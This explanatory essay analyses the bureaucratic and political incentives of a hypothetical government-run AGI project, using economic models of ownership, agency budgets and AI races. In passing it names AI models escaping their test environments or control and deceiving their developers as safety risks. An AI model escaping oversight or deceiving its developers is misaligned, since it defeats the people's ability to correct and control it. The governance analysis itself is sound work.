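# Bureaucratic and Political Incentives in a State-Run AGI Project

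## What a state-run AGI project would be

A state-run AGI project is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which a government has the final say over the laboratory. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. No government today runs a frontier AGI laboratory, meaning one that builds the most capable general models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build those models, and the people who decide when to train and release them ultimately answer to investors. In a state-run project, those people would answer to a president, a legislature and an agency. Whether they would be more or less careful depends largely on what those superiors reward and punish.

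China comes closest to an exception. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a deliberate state strategy backed by government policy and capital. This backing gives Beijing influence over the developers, possibly a great deal. But the developers are still companies, and the committee rates their models as near the frontier but not at it.

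### From a forecast to an official proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected national security to make it necessary. In his account, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He left open how the project would be organized. He wrote that its competence was perhaps the most important unknown, and that hardly anyone had worked on the problem.

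Within months the idea had official backing from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The first of the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority grade for defense orders, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others.

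Neither measure concerns safety. The commission also defines the goal loosely, describing AGI in one sentence both as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is much higher, and a director working to that text could announce success on meeting either.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who brought the idea to his colleagues, told Axios early in 2025 that the project would have to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies", with the details left to the executive branch. When the interviewer raised the risk of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than China's, and that the country would have to deal with the risks along the way. He didn't say in that reply how the government would respond to a bad test result.

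Two years later, Congress has not created such a program. The closest federal program is the Genesis Mission, in which the Energy Department applies AI to scientific research.

### Who would hold the final say

"Final say" here means the power to decide matters that no contract or statute has already settled, such as whether to start the next training run or whether a model is ready for release. A government could get that power in several ways.

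The most direct form is an agency laboratory. Its staff are civil servants on government pay, and its director reports to the head of an agency. The US Naval Research Laboratory works like this. In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the site and equipment, while a company, university or consortium employs the staff and runs it under contract. Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb, has had this form since 1943. The form still has support in Washington. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes a government-owned, contractor-operated factory for drones.

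A government could also nationalize an existing company, by buying the shares or taking them under a law, and leave the staff, models and customers in place. Ackerman (2026) was still calling for this step on October 30, 2026, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. The Trump administration considered a similar takeover of Spirit Airlines earlier in 2026, but it could not reach a deal and the airline closed (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI*). A nationalized AI company would still have paying customers, so its managers would keep some of their commercial incentives and gain political ones.

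The government could instead merge the leading companies, by negotiation or by force. Aschenbrenner expects something like a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud providers and the government, with a relationship to the Defense Department like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he describes the companies' consent. A merger would end the race among American firms, but it would also leave few people outside the project with the equipment and knowledge to check its work.

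Like Kuiken's "contract vehicles", his comparison with Boeing leaves unclear who would control the project. If a company decides how to build and test a model and the government only buys the result, that is procurement, however much the government spends. The project is state-run if officials can overrule the company on whether to proceed, even if no civil servant works on it. We can't tell which of these the commission has proposed until the contract is written.

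Most of the political talk in 2026 has been about the government taking minority stakes in AI companies, which falls short of state control. On June 5 President Trump told reporters that the government might take such stakes, and *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates. The administration had already taken a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Reports emerged in July that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake, worth $42.6 billion at the company's valuation at the time. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) described the talks as being at an early stage and noted that the plan might need an act of Congress.

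The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to its power over that company. US Steel gave the government a "golden share" to win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel, and that share lets officials veto plant closures and certain other decisions. A 10 percent stake without such rights may give them less power.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is hard to classify as a state-run project. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in stock, with voting rights, to a public fund. The president would appoint the fund's seven-member board, and the Senate would confirm it. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Half the votes would probably be enough to block a company's decision,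 but the board would need more to direct the company's daily work, so the bill would create something closer to a veto than to a state-run project.

The fund would also bring a profit motive into politics. It could pay out 5 percent of the average market value of its stock each year, and Sanders estimates a first dividend of about $1,000 per person. A board that held back a model for safety might lower the share price, and with it the dividend voters had come to expect. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress. Cappelletti and Kim report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders he favored public equity but could not support 50 percent.

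### Who answers to whom

Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal, and the person who does it an agent. Problems arise because the agent has different interests and usually better information. A state-run AGI project would be a long chain of such pairs, running from voters down to the researchers who train the model.

Public choice theory uses the tools of economics to study the people in that chain as people with interests of their own. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped found it in the mid-twentieth century. It assumes that someone who wants promotion, money or a quiet life in a company will want much the same in a government department. Many officials do care about the public good, and some take the job for its sake, but public choice theorists warn against designing an institution that works only if all of them do. The theory also applies to voters. A single vote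 almost never decides an election, so a citizen gains next to nothing by studying how a government tests its AI models, and few will bother.

The chain would look roughly like this in the United States:

| Who | Answers to | Likely rewards | Likely punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Voters | A visible national success before an election | A failure that voters trace to the White House |
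| Member of Congress | Voters of one state or district | Jobs and spending at home | Lost local money, a vote that an opponent can attack |
| Agency head | President and congressional committees | A larger budget and mission, the president's confidence | Dismissal, a hostile hearing, a budget cut |
| Laboratory director | Agency head | Milestones on time | Delay, scandal, loss of the post |
| Contractor | Agency, through the contract | Fees, renewal, further work | Penalties, loss of the contract |
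| Researcher | Director or contractor | Scientific credit, promotion | Loss of the job or of a security clearance |

The agency head answers to both the president, who can dismiss the head, and Congress, which controls the money and usually grants it through an annual law called an appropriation. Pleasing one may anger the other. The researcher who sees a worrying test result is at the bottom of the hierarchy and has the least power to act on it. Word of the result has to pass up through several people who each have some reason to soften it.

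Secrecy can cut off the top of the chain. Aschenbrenner points out that neither Congress at large nor even the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AGI project, which would at least give legislators a say in who runs it.

A company's chain is shorter. Investors supply money and want a return. They normally elect a board, the board hires and dismisses the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the researchers. A successful product makes everyone in the chain richer, while a lost market or a collapsing share price can cost the chief executive the job. The company also faces outside pressure, because customers can leave for a rival and people harmed by the product can sue. A government laboratory faces less of both pressures, since its main user is the government itself and suing a government is often harder.

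The AI companies don't follow the textbook exactly either. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Aschenbrenner writes that the laboratories' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and took him back within days.

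### What "safer" means

Almost everyone involved says they favor safety, so we need a narrower definition of the word to distinguish one kind of laboratory from another. We can define it by four decisions that any organization building AGI would face. In each, the careful choice requires someone to give something up.

A laboratory may have to delay a model because of bad test results. Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which measurements of a system's alignment (whether it reliably pursues what its developers intend) come back ambiguous. Three more months might clear them up, but there are intelligence reports that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. A company that waits three months loses sales and perhaps its lead. A government director does not need the sales but may have promised the agency head a date, and the agency head may have promised it to the president.

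Safety work that brings no visible gain has to compete for money. Much of it consists of tests that find no problems and precautions against events that never happen. A chief executive must justify this spending to investors who want a return. An agency head must justify it every year to legislators who want visible results, and it is unclear whether legislators are more patient than investors.

When a laboratory promptly reports an incident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or a nearly successful theft, other laboratories can learn from it. But a company that reports one risks lawsuits and a fall in its share price, while an official risks a hearing and the end of a career. Officials can also classify the incident and legally keep quiet about it, an option that companies mostly lack.

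The last decision is whether to refuse a dangerous use. A private laboratory can turn a customer away and accept the loss, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its model Claude suggests that refusing a government can seriously harm a company. In a state-run laboratory, the government is both owner and customer, so someone inside has to disobey a superior to refuse. Aschenbrenner trusts long-standing norms to hold in this situation, such as the norm that generals refuse illegal orders.

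Here, one laboratory is safer than another if it more often makes the careful choice when the evidence calls for it. Stopping all work at the first doubt would not make a laboratory safer in this sense. The definition also excludes protection against foreign spies, which a government may be better at regardless of its incentives.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has observed a government making these decisions about AGI, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. Formal models show how people would act given certain rewards, and are only as good as their assumptions about those rewards. Statistical comparisons of public and private operators use data on real behavior, but from plants and services whose dangers people have understood for decades. Accident investigations can reveal who pressed whom to go ahead, but investigators rarely study cases where the same pressure did no harm.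 The Manhattan Project resembles an AGI project in scale and secrecy, but it is a single case, and it was a wartime program with a fairly clear endpoint.

The comparison is also uneven. Companies already run frontier laboratories, and critics can point to years of their conduct, including missed commitments, hurried releases and boardroom quarrels. The state-run laboratory is still hypothetical, so it's easy to imagine it with either the virtues of an ideal civil service or the vices of the worst government program.

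## Formal models of ownership: who has reason to cut safety

Ownership of an AI laboratory matters because contracts leave things out. If a government could write a contract that listed every test, every precaution and every circumstance in which the laboratory must stop, it would make no difference who owned the laboratory. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, makes this point about public services in general. Economists call the owner's final say over what the contract leaves out "residual control rights".

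Safety at a frontier laboratory is hard to put into a contract. A contract can require tests for dangerous abilities before release, but it can hardly specify how much effort the testers must make or which odd results should stop the release. Everyone involved may know that the testing was half-hearted and still be unable to prove it to a judge. Economists call quality that is hard to specify or prove in this way non-contractible.

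### Shortcuts and improvements

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) developed the best-known model of the problem in *The Proper Scope of Government*, with prisons in mind. We can apply it to an AI laboratory by letting "cost" include time as well as money and reading "quality" as safety.

A manager runs a facility for the government and can work on two things. Effort *e* goes into shortcuts, which save c(e) but lower quality by b(e). In a laboratory, the manager might find that cutting testing from six weeks to two still satisfies the wording of the contract. Effort *i* goes into improvements, such as a better method for detecting deception by a model. These improvements are worth β(i) after implementation costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, and both kinds of effort have diminishing returns.

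The official and the manager can both see the effort and its results, but neither can prove them in court, so they can't agree on a price in advance. They bargain once the idea exists, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gains 50:50.

If the manager is a contractor who owns the facility, he can take a shortcut without anyone's permission. He keeps all of c(e), and the government suffers b(e). He earns nothing from an improvement unless the government agrees to pay for it, so he gets half of β(i).

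If the government owns the facility, shortcuts as well as improvements need the official's approval. The two sides bargain over the saving minus the damage, so the employee has a reason to care about the damage. But the employee is in a weaker position than the contractor, because the official can hire someone else and still use part of the idea. Here λ is the share of an idea's gains that would be lost without the employee who had it. An irreplaceable employee (λ = 1) gets half the gains, and one with λ = 0.5 gets a quarter.

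The manager keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly the 1 that it costs. This gives a pair of conditions for each form of ownership, and another pair for the ideal case in which a contract could cover everything:

| | Effort on shortcuts | Effort on improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Contractor owns | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Government owns | ½λ[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | ½λβ′(i) = 1 |

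The damage b′(e) is missing from the contractor's condition, and the paper's five propositions follow mostly from this.

1. A contractor puts too much effort into shortcuts and too little into improvements.
2. A government employee puts too little into both, and puts less into improvements than a contractor would unless λ = 1.
3. Contracting out is better if shortcuts do little damage. It is also better if there is little to save by shortcuts and employees are replaceable, because the contractor's stronger interest in improvements then decides the matter.
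4. Government ownership is better if the damage from shortcuts nearly cancels the savings, as long as employees are close to irreplaceable or there is little to improve.
5. Costs are always lower under a contractor, but quality can be higher or lower.

In this model, public employees care no more about safety than contractors do, and if anything they have less reason to come up with ideas for improving it. But public ownership adds an official who can refuse a shortcut.

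### A worked example

Let c = 20√e and β = 20√i, and let b = θc, where θ is the value of the safety lost for each unit saved. (Hart and colleagues assume that damage never rises more slowly as effort grows, which b = θc breaks. The net saving (1 − θ)c still has diminishing returns when θ is below 1, so each condition in the table has a single solution.)

The contractor chooses e = 100 and i = 25 whatever θ is. The total surplus, meaning the combined gains of the contractor and the public over the basic service in the contract, is 175 − 200θ. Under government ownership, the surplus is 75[1 + (1 − θ)²] if λ = 1 and 43.75[1 + (1 − θ)²] if λ = 0.5.

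| Safety lost per unit saved (θ) | Ideal | Contractor | Government, λ = 1 | Government, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 164 | 135 | 123 | 71.8 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 75 | 93.8 | 54.7 |
| 0.8 | 104 | 15 | 78 | 45.5 |

Government ownership is better when θ exceeds 1/3 if employees are irreplaceable, or about 0.63 if λ = 0.5. Top AI researchers are few and hard to replace, which suggests a high λ, at least until AI systems can do most of their work.

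These figures compare total surplus, and the laboratory with the larger surplus isn't always the safer one. On safety alone, measured as improvements minus the damage from shortcuts, the contractor scores 100 − 200θ and the government laboratory with λ = 0.5 scores 50 − 50θ(1 − θ). The government laboratory is therefore safer when θ is above about 0.30. Between 0.30 and 0.63, it is safer than the contractor but produces less total surplus, because it gives up so much in savings and new ideas. A legislature could reasonably choose either one in that range.

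### An official who cares less about safety

So far the official has wanted exactly what the public wants. Hart and colleagues relax this when they discuss corruption and patronage, but they don't work out what happens if the official simply undervalues safety or is in a hurry. The following extension is therefore not theirs. Let the official value each unit of savings at *k* and each unit of safety at *w*, where the public values both at 1. A high *k* represents a political deadline. The government employee now bargains over kc − wb + wβ, and the contractor gets half of wβ for an improvement. With λ = 0.5 and θ = 0.8, the results are:

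| Official's weights | Surplus: government | Surplus: contractor | Safety: government | Safety: contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, w = 1 | 45.5 | 15 | 42 | −60 |
| k = 1, w = 0.2 | 13.7 | −41 | −23.6 | −140 |
| k = 4, w = 0.2 | −44 | −41 | −143.6 | −140 |

An official who gives safety a fifth of its proper weight does a lot of harm, but the government laboratory still does better than the contractor, which also does worse because this official pays less for improvements. Adding the deadline removes the laboratory's advantage, because its employee, who was previously rewarded for little except improvements, now cuts almost as many corners as the contractor.

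The surpluses become equal at about k = 3.9, and at almost the same k for an official who values safety fully (w = 1). Caring about safety therefore offers less protection against a deadline than one might expect. When staff are irreplaceable (λ = 1) and w = 0.2, the advantage disappears at a lower k, about 2.2, because an employee who can claim a bigger share of the reward also works harder on the shortcuts the official wants.

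The numbers are invented, and the comparison favors the contractor because it assumes that the contractor saves its own money and time and gets no payment for beating the official's deadline. A bonus that doubled the value of each saving to the contractor would lower its surplus in the last row from −41 to about −301. A government in a hurry could make either arrangement work badly.

Hart and colleagues assume that a shortcut never harms society by more than it saves, although they note that the opposite case is easy to analyze. For AGI, the case where the harm exceeds the saving matters most. If θ = 2, a fully public-spirited official approves no shortcuts and the government laboratory with λ = 0.5 keeps a surplus of 43.75, while the contractor's surplus falls to −225. But an official with k = 1 and w = 0.2 will approve any shortcut whose harm is less than five times the saving.

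Hart and colleagues also consider officials who are not public-spirited, and whether these officials favor privatization depends on their motives. A corrupt politician prefers to privatize because the buyer of a facility can expect half the future surplus and will pay a bribe up to that amount. Someone hoping to become its public manager has no job security and, in the model, would pay nothing. A politician who wants to give jobs to supporters prefers to keep the work in-house. This wastes money but may raise quality, and Hart and colleagues suggest that the state airlines Air France and Lufthansa were perhaps too good for this reason. Lazy politicians are another argument against contracting, because a contract they write badly binds the government for years.

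### How well the model fits an AI laboratory

The official's veto works only if the official understands the shortcut being proposed. In the model, the official sees the damage from each shortcut as clearly as the employee does. In an AGI project, the official might not know that the testers had dropped their most difficult test unless someone reported it. An agency that owned the laboratory but had no technical staff of its own would be unable to use much of the power that ownership gives it.

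A government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory can be "private" in the model, even on federal land. Hart and colleagues count a company that buys the right to run a government's prison for some years as the holder of residual control rights during those years. For the laboratory to count as public by that standard, the state would have to keep the decisions on training and release, not just own the building and the chips.

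The paper also applies the model to weapons and foreign policy, and an AGI project resembles both. Hart and colleagues favor private suppliers for weapons, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and because new ideas matter a great deal. That argument applies fairly well to an AI model's abilities, which a buyer can test against a stated target, but badly to safety.

"The Proper Scope of Government" favors in-house provision for foreign policy because nobody can foresee what the government will want. A privatized State Department could demand a high price each time a president changed course. Similarly, if officials wanted a three-month delay that their contract with a private AGI developer did not mention, they would have to pay for it, and the company would know that they could not get it from anyone else. The case for state control is strong here because it assumes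 only that officials will sometimes want to stop, whether or not they are wise.

Hart's 2003 paper adds the question of whether a government that uses contractors should hire one company to build a facility and another to run it, or give both jobs to the same company. A company that only builds the facility will do so as cheaply as the contract allows. If it will also run the facility, it has a reason to make it easy to run, but also to save on running costs in ways the government never intended. Hart's example is an electric fence that lets a prison employ fewer guards. The equivalent in an AI laboratory might be a developer that designs its model to need less human monitoring, which could be an advance or a saving the government never intended. Hart recommends separate contracts if the building is easier to specify than the service, and a combined contract if the service is easier, but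 neither looks easy to specify for AGI.

*Is public ownership or privatisation better* (2025), a World Inequality Lab working paper, does not accept this way of thinking. Where government can set the terms in regulation, the paper dismisses as "evidence-free assertions" the thesis that private contractors invariably cut costs and innovate more. Hart and colleagues would agree about the terms a government can set, but they treat regulation as another incomplete contract. The dispute is therefore over how much of what matters a regulator can write down. The complaint about evidence is fair for the 1997 paper, which rests on a handful of prison reports.

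The model fits AI companies least well in its treatment of customers. Its contractor sells only to the government, whereas AI companies sell to millions of people and compete with each other. Hart and colleagues show that private supply reaches the ideal if buyers can judge quality and suppliers compete at every level of quality, because every loss of quality then lowers the price. This may work for chatbot mistakes that users can see, but it won't work for the risk that a model escapes control, because customers can't see that risk and most of the harm would fall on other people.

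### Pay, attention and motivation

Under either form of ownership, the employer also has to manage people who do several jobs at once. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a worker who divides attention between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. Their main example is a teacher who neglects to teach curiosity and creative thinking because pay depends on test scores. An AI laboratory can easily measure whether a training run finishes on time, but not how hard someone looked for a hidden flaw.

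In the model, workers do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. If the unmeasured task is essential, and any attention given to one task is taken from the other, the best contract is a fixed wage, because even a small bonus on the measured task would draw all the worker's attention to it. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind financial risk.

The rule is less strict when the tasks affect each other in other ways. The best reward for the measured task is then proportional to B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more attention to the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes the other more burdensome and negative if it makes the other easier. C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. So a bonus for capability does less harm if safety research also helps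 researchers build more capable models, but the bonus should shrink, possibly to zero, if the two compete for researchers' time.

Flat salaries in a civil service laboratory may weaken the staff's incentive to favor measured work over safety, but salary is only one kind of reward. A director who will lose the post for missing a milestone has a very strong incentive to put it first, whatever the pay scale. Staff at AI companies often own shares, which complicates the comparison with a state laboratory. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a contractor who owns an asset cares about its future value and needs strong rewards for current output to balance that concern. Shareholding researchers have a similar reason to protect the company's future, but only against accidents that would hurt the company.

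Their remedy is to divide the work. One person should do the tasks that are easy to measure and receive strong rewards for performance, while another should do the tasks that are hard to measure and receive weak rewards. A laboratory could put its safety testers in a separate unit on fixed salaries. Somebody would still have to settle disagreements between that unit and the rest of the laboratory, and the outcome would depend on that person's incentives.

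Many people would join an AGI project because they believed in it. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) studies organizations whose staff care about a mission, such as public agencies and nonprofits. If staff and superiors share the mission, the organization has less need for strong financial incentives, although the match can entrench conservatism and resistance to new ideas. A cautious, slightly stubborn staff might be desirable before a dangerous release. But researchers who joined to make AI safe might not share a mission with superiors who wanted to beat China.

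*Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001), by the same two economists, gives a different answer to the ownership question. It finds that a public good should belong to whichever party values its benefits more, even if the other party makes the key investment. A government that speaks for everyone at risk should value safety more than a company does, which favors state ownership. But this argument depends on how much the officials in charge value safety, so it fails if *w* is low. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2010), in *Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods*, shows that the rule also fails when some of the people involved are indispensable, as a small group of leading AI researchers may well be. The choice of owner then also depends on technology and the nature of those people's skills.

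### Competition between laboratories

None of these models includes a race, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and doom becomes more likely. Past a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

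This weakens the case for private laboratories, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve matters in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could also lead private rivals to slow down. The government's caution is an assumption of the model. The program that the USCC recommended has a mandate to race, so a public laboratory built on that mandate would be one more fast competitor. Merging the companies is closer to the model's other remedy, consolidation, although it would leave any foreign rival in place.

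Economists don't agree on how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, begins with the American and German atomic bomb projects of 1942 and finds that extra players make a race less reckless. In that model the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless one determines how much activity is possible in equilibrium. Polborn's answer therefore depends on the model's set-up. A merger that left one American and one Chinese project would lower the risk in the 2026 model but might raise it in the 2025 one.

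*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives illustrative numbers for a similar race. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard (the danger of catastrophe added up over the period) by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of a head start and π the prize's share of what is at stake. Under a common rule for all laboratories, the threshold is *r*. With three laboratories, the threshold is 8.3 percent a month for racers and 0.25 percent under the common rule. In this example, racers take 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6 percent chance under the common rule.

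Gan takes the assumed 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one careful laboratory. If only one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to only 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. A government that nationalized one company and ran it impeccably could expect something like this result. Secrecy might make it worse. Gan summarizes Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, as finding that rivals have more trouble keeping to a slow pace when they can hide their capabilities.

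Liability could restrain private companies in a way that it mostly could not restrain a state laboratory. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that a race to AGI stops only if developers themselves bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much private liability this would take. However, no company could pay for the worst outcomes.

A single state laboratory with no rivals would not have to race for the prize, so only the discount rate, *r*, would remain in Gan's formula. Gan sets *r* at 3 percent a year, which is roughly an investor's rate, but officials may be much less patient. By the same formula, a lone laboratory whose director discounted the future at 8.3 percent a month would move as fast as the three racing companies. At that rate, a success loses half its value in a little over eight months, which may be about right for a president approaching an election.

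## Formal models of budgets, agencies and legislators

A state laboratory with no rivals would still have to ask a legislature for money every year, and it would know far more about its own work than the legislators did. The economist William Niskanen introduced the best-known model of this relationship in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed it in his book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971).

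### Niskanen's agency

The head of the agency wants the largest possible budget. Niskanen argues that salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with the budget, and that even an official who mainly wants to do good needs money to do it. The agency offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a total amount of work for a total sum instead of selling by the unit, and the sponsor can only accept or reject the offer. The agency knows what the work is worth to the sponsor, but the sponsor doesn't know what the work costs.

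Suppose an amount of work *Q* is worth 100Q − Q² to the sponsor and costs the agency 40Q. One more unit is worth 100 − 2Q, so the efficient output is Q = 30, where the last unit is worth the 40 it costs. The sponsor gets 2,100 of value for 1,200, a surplus of 900.

The agency will instead offer the output for which the sponsor would accept the largest budget. That output is Q = 50, with a budget of 2,500, which leaves the sponsor no surplus. The work costs only 2,000, so the agency has 500 to spend as it likes, which economists call slack. It could produce up to 60 before costs exceeded the budget, but the sponsor would pay only 2,400 for that output.

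The result depends on costs:

| Cost per unit | Efficient output | Surplus at efficient output | Agency's output | Agency's budget | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 400 | 40 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 625 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 900 | 50 | 2,500 | 500 |

At a cost of 60, the agency produces twice the efficient amount, but an auditor would find no waste because the agency does each unit of work as cheaply as possible. As the cost falls to 50, the agency's output grows by ten units and the efficient output by five. Below 50, cheaper production only adds slack. Niskanen concludes that new agencies watch their costs closely, while older ones, or those facing a rapid rise in demand, have little reason to. An AGI project might quickly lose its reason to watch costs if better algorithms kept making its work cheaper.

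In an AGI project, *Q* could stand for training runs, computing power or staff, all of which a committee can count. If it stands for capability, overproduction wastes money and also puts the public at risk. If each unit costs 40 and adds a public risk valued at 20 that neither side takes into account, the efficient output falls to 20, but the agency still produces 50. The public then pays 2,500 for 2,500 of value and bears another 1,000 in risk. If *Q* stands for safety tests, overproduction uses extra money and time but makes an accident less likely, and many people would forgive it.

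However, the legislature may want too little safety. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, points out that a sponsor's demand leaves out benefits to people it cannot tax. Foreigners and future generations would gain a lot from a safe AGI project and pay nothing toward it. If Congress counted only half the value of safety in the example, an agency with costs of 40 would supply 20 units. That is more than the 10 Congress would have chosen, but less than the 30 that everyone affected, taken together, would want.

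Niskanen also expects agencies to put considerable effort into raising demand, for instance by citing a military "requirement" that the country must meet whatever the cost. Suppliers, who also gain from a large program, help them. A laboratory director could raise demand by citing a report that China was ahead, whether or not it was true.

His favorite remedy is competition between agencies. He would let agencies take over each other's work, and he thought reformers make agencies less efficient by merging them. For AGI, this advice conflicts with several race models in which an extra competitor makes catastrophe more likely. Two government laboratories competing for one appropriation might give Congress better information about costs, but they might also have more reason to hurry.

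### A sponsor that bargains

The legislature in this model has surprisingly little power over the agency. Bendor and Moe (1985) list the agency's advantages: a near monopoly on information about costs, perfect knowledge of what legislators want, the power to make take-it-or-leave-it proposals, and often the help of a committee that wants more of the service than other legislators do. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) notes that Niskanen first assumed passive sponsors and later gave legislators interests of their own.

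Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, keep the budget-maximizing official but let the committee decide. It pays a fixed price per unit and chooses how many units to buy. What happens then depends on who speaks first. With a cost of 40 per unit, their formulas give these results:

| Supplier | Committee reveals its demand first | Committee makes the supplier name its terms first |
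|---|---|---|
| Budget-maximizing agency | Price 50, output 25 | Price 40, output 30 |
| Profit-seeking contractor | Price 70, output 15 | Price 40, output 30 |

An agency that doesn't know the committee's demand reports its true costs, because at any given price it gets the largest budget by promising as much work as that price will cover. An agency that knows the demand overcharges, and the committee buys less than the efficient amount. A contractor that knows the demand overcharges by more. In a numerical example, the committee gains 900 if it conceals its demand, 625 if it reveals it to the agency and 225 if it reveals it to the contractor. Officials who want larger budgets therefore don't necessarily produce too much, and hiring a company instead can leave the committee worse off.

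*The sponsor strikes back* likewise finds that a sponsor gets a better deal by understating its demand or publicly committing to a lower one. A Congress that adopted the USCC's recommendation would do the opposite by announcing at the outset that it wanted AGI urgently.

Audits would deter an agency from hiding its costs only if getting caught left it worse off than honesty would. Suppose that an honest agency gets 1,200 for 30 units and one that hides its costs gets 2,500 for 50. If Congress still pays a caught agency the 1,200 it would have received for being honest, the agency loses nothing by trying. If Congress instead cuts off all funds, hiding costs is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds 52 percent. But few directors would believe that Congress would cut off a project it considered essential to national security.

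Secrecy would bring back some of the legislators' helplessness that Niskanen assumed. Miller and Moe think his model probably fits best where a school board puts a single tax proposal to the voters, who can only accept or reject it. Most members of Congress would be in much the same position as those voters if a few colleagues with clearances brought them a classified budget total for the AGI project.

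### Do officials want larger budgets?

The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected in 1974 that an official who puts the whole budget into output has nothing left to spend freely. They thought officials would also value slack, the money left over after production costs. In the example with a cost of 40, an agency that wanted only slack would produce the efficient 30 units, charge 2,100 and keep 900. In *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, Wyckoff predicts that modern US federal agencies will behave more like this agency than like Niskanen's budget maximizers.

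Slack might be good for safety, because a worried director could use it to pay for research that no committee had asked for, though another director would buy more chips. *Discretionary Authority and Prioritizing in Government Agencies* (Schinkel, Tóth and Tuinstra, 2014) models a related choice, in which an agency head uses the discretionary part of the budget to influence which cases the staff take up. But Miller and Moe observe that the more officials value slack over total budget, the more they behave like profit-seeking contractors, so the desire for slack would also make a state laboratory more like a private one.

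Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that senior officials care much about budgets. Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, explain his reasoning. Senior officials do most of the work of winning a larger budget, while their juniors get most of the benefit. Senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in a small unit close to power, and they try to move routine management elsewhere. Dunleavy called this "bureau-shaping".

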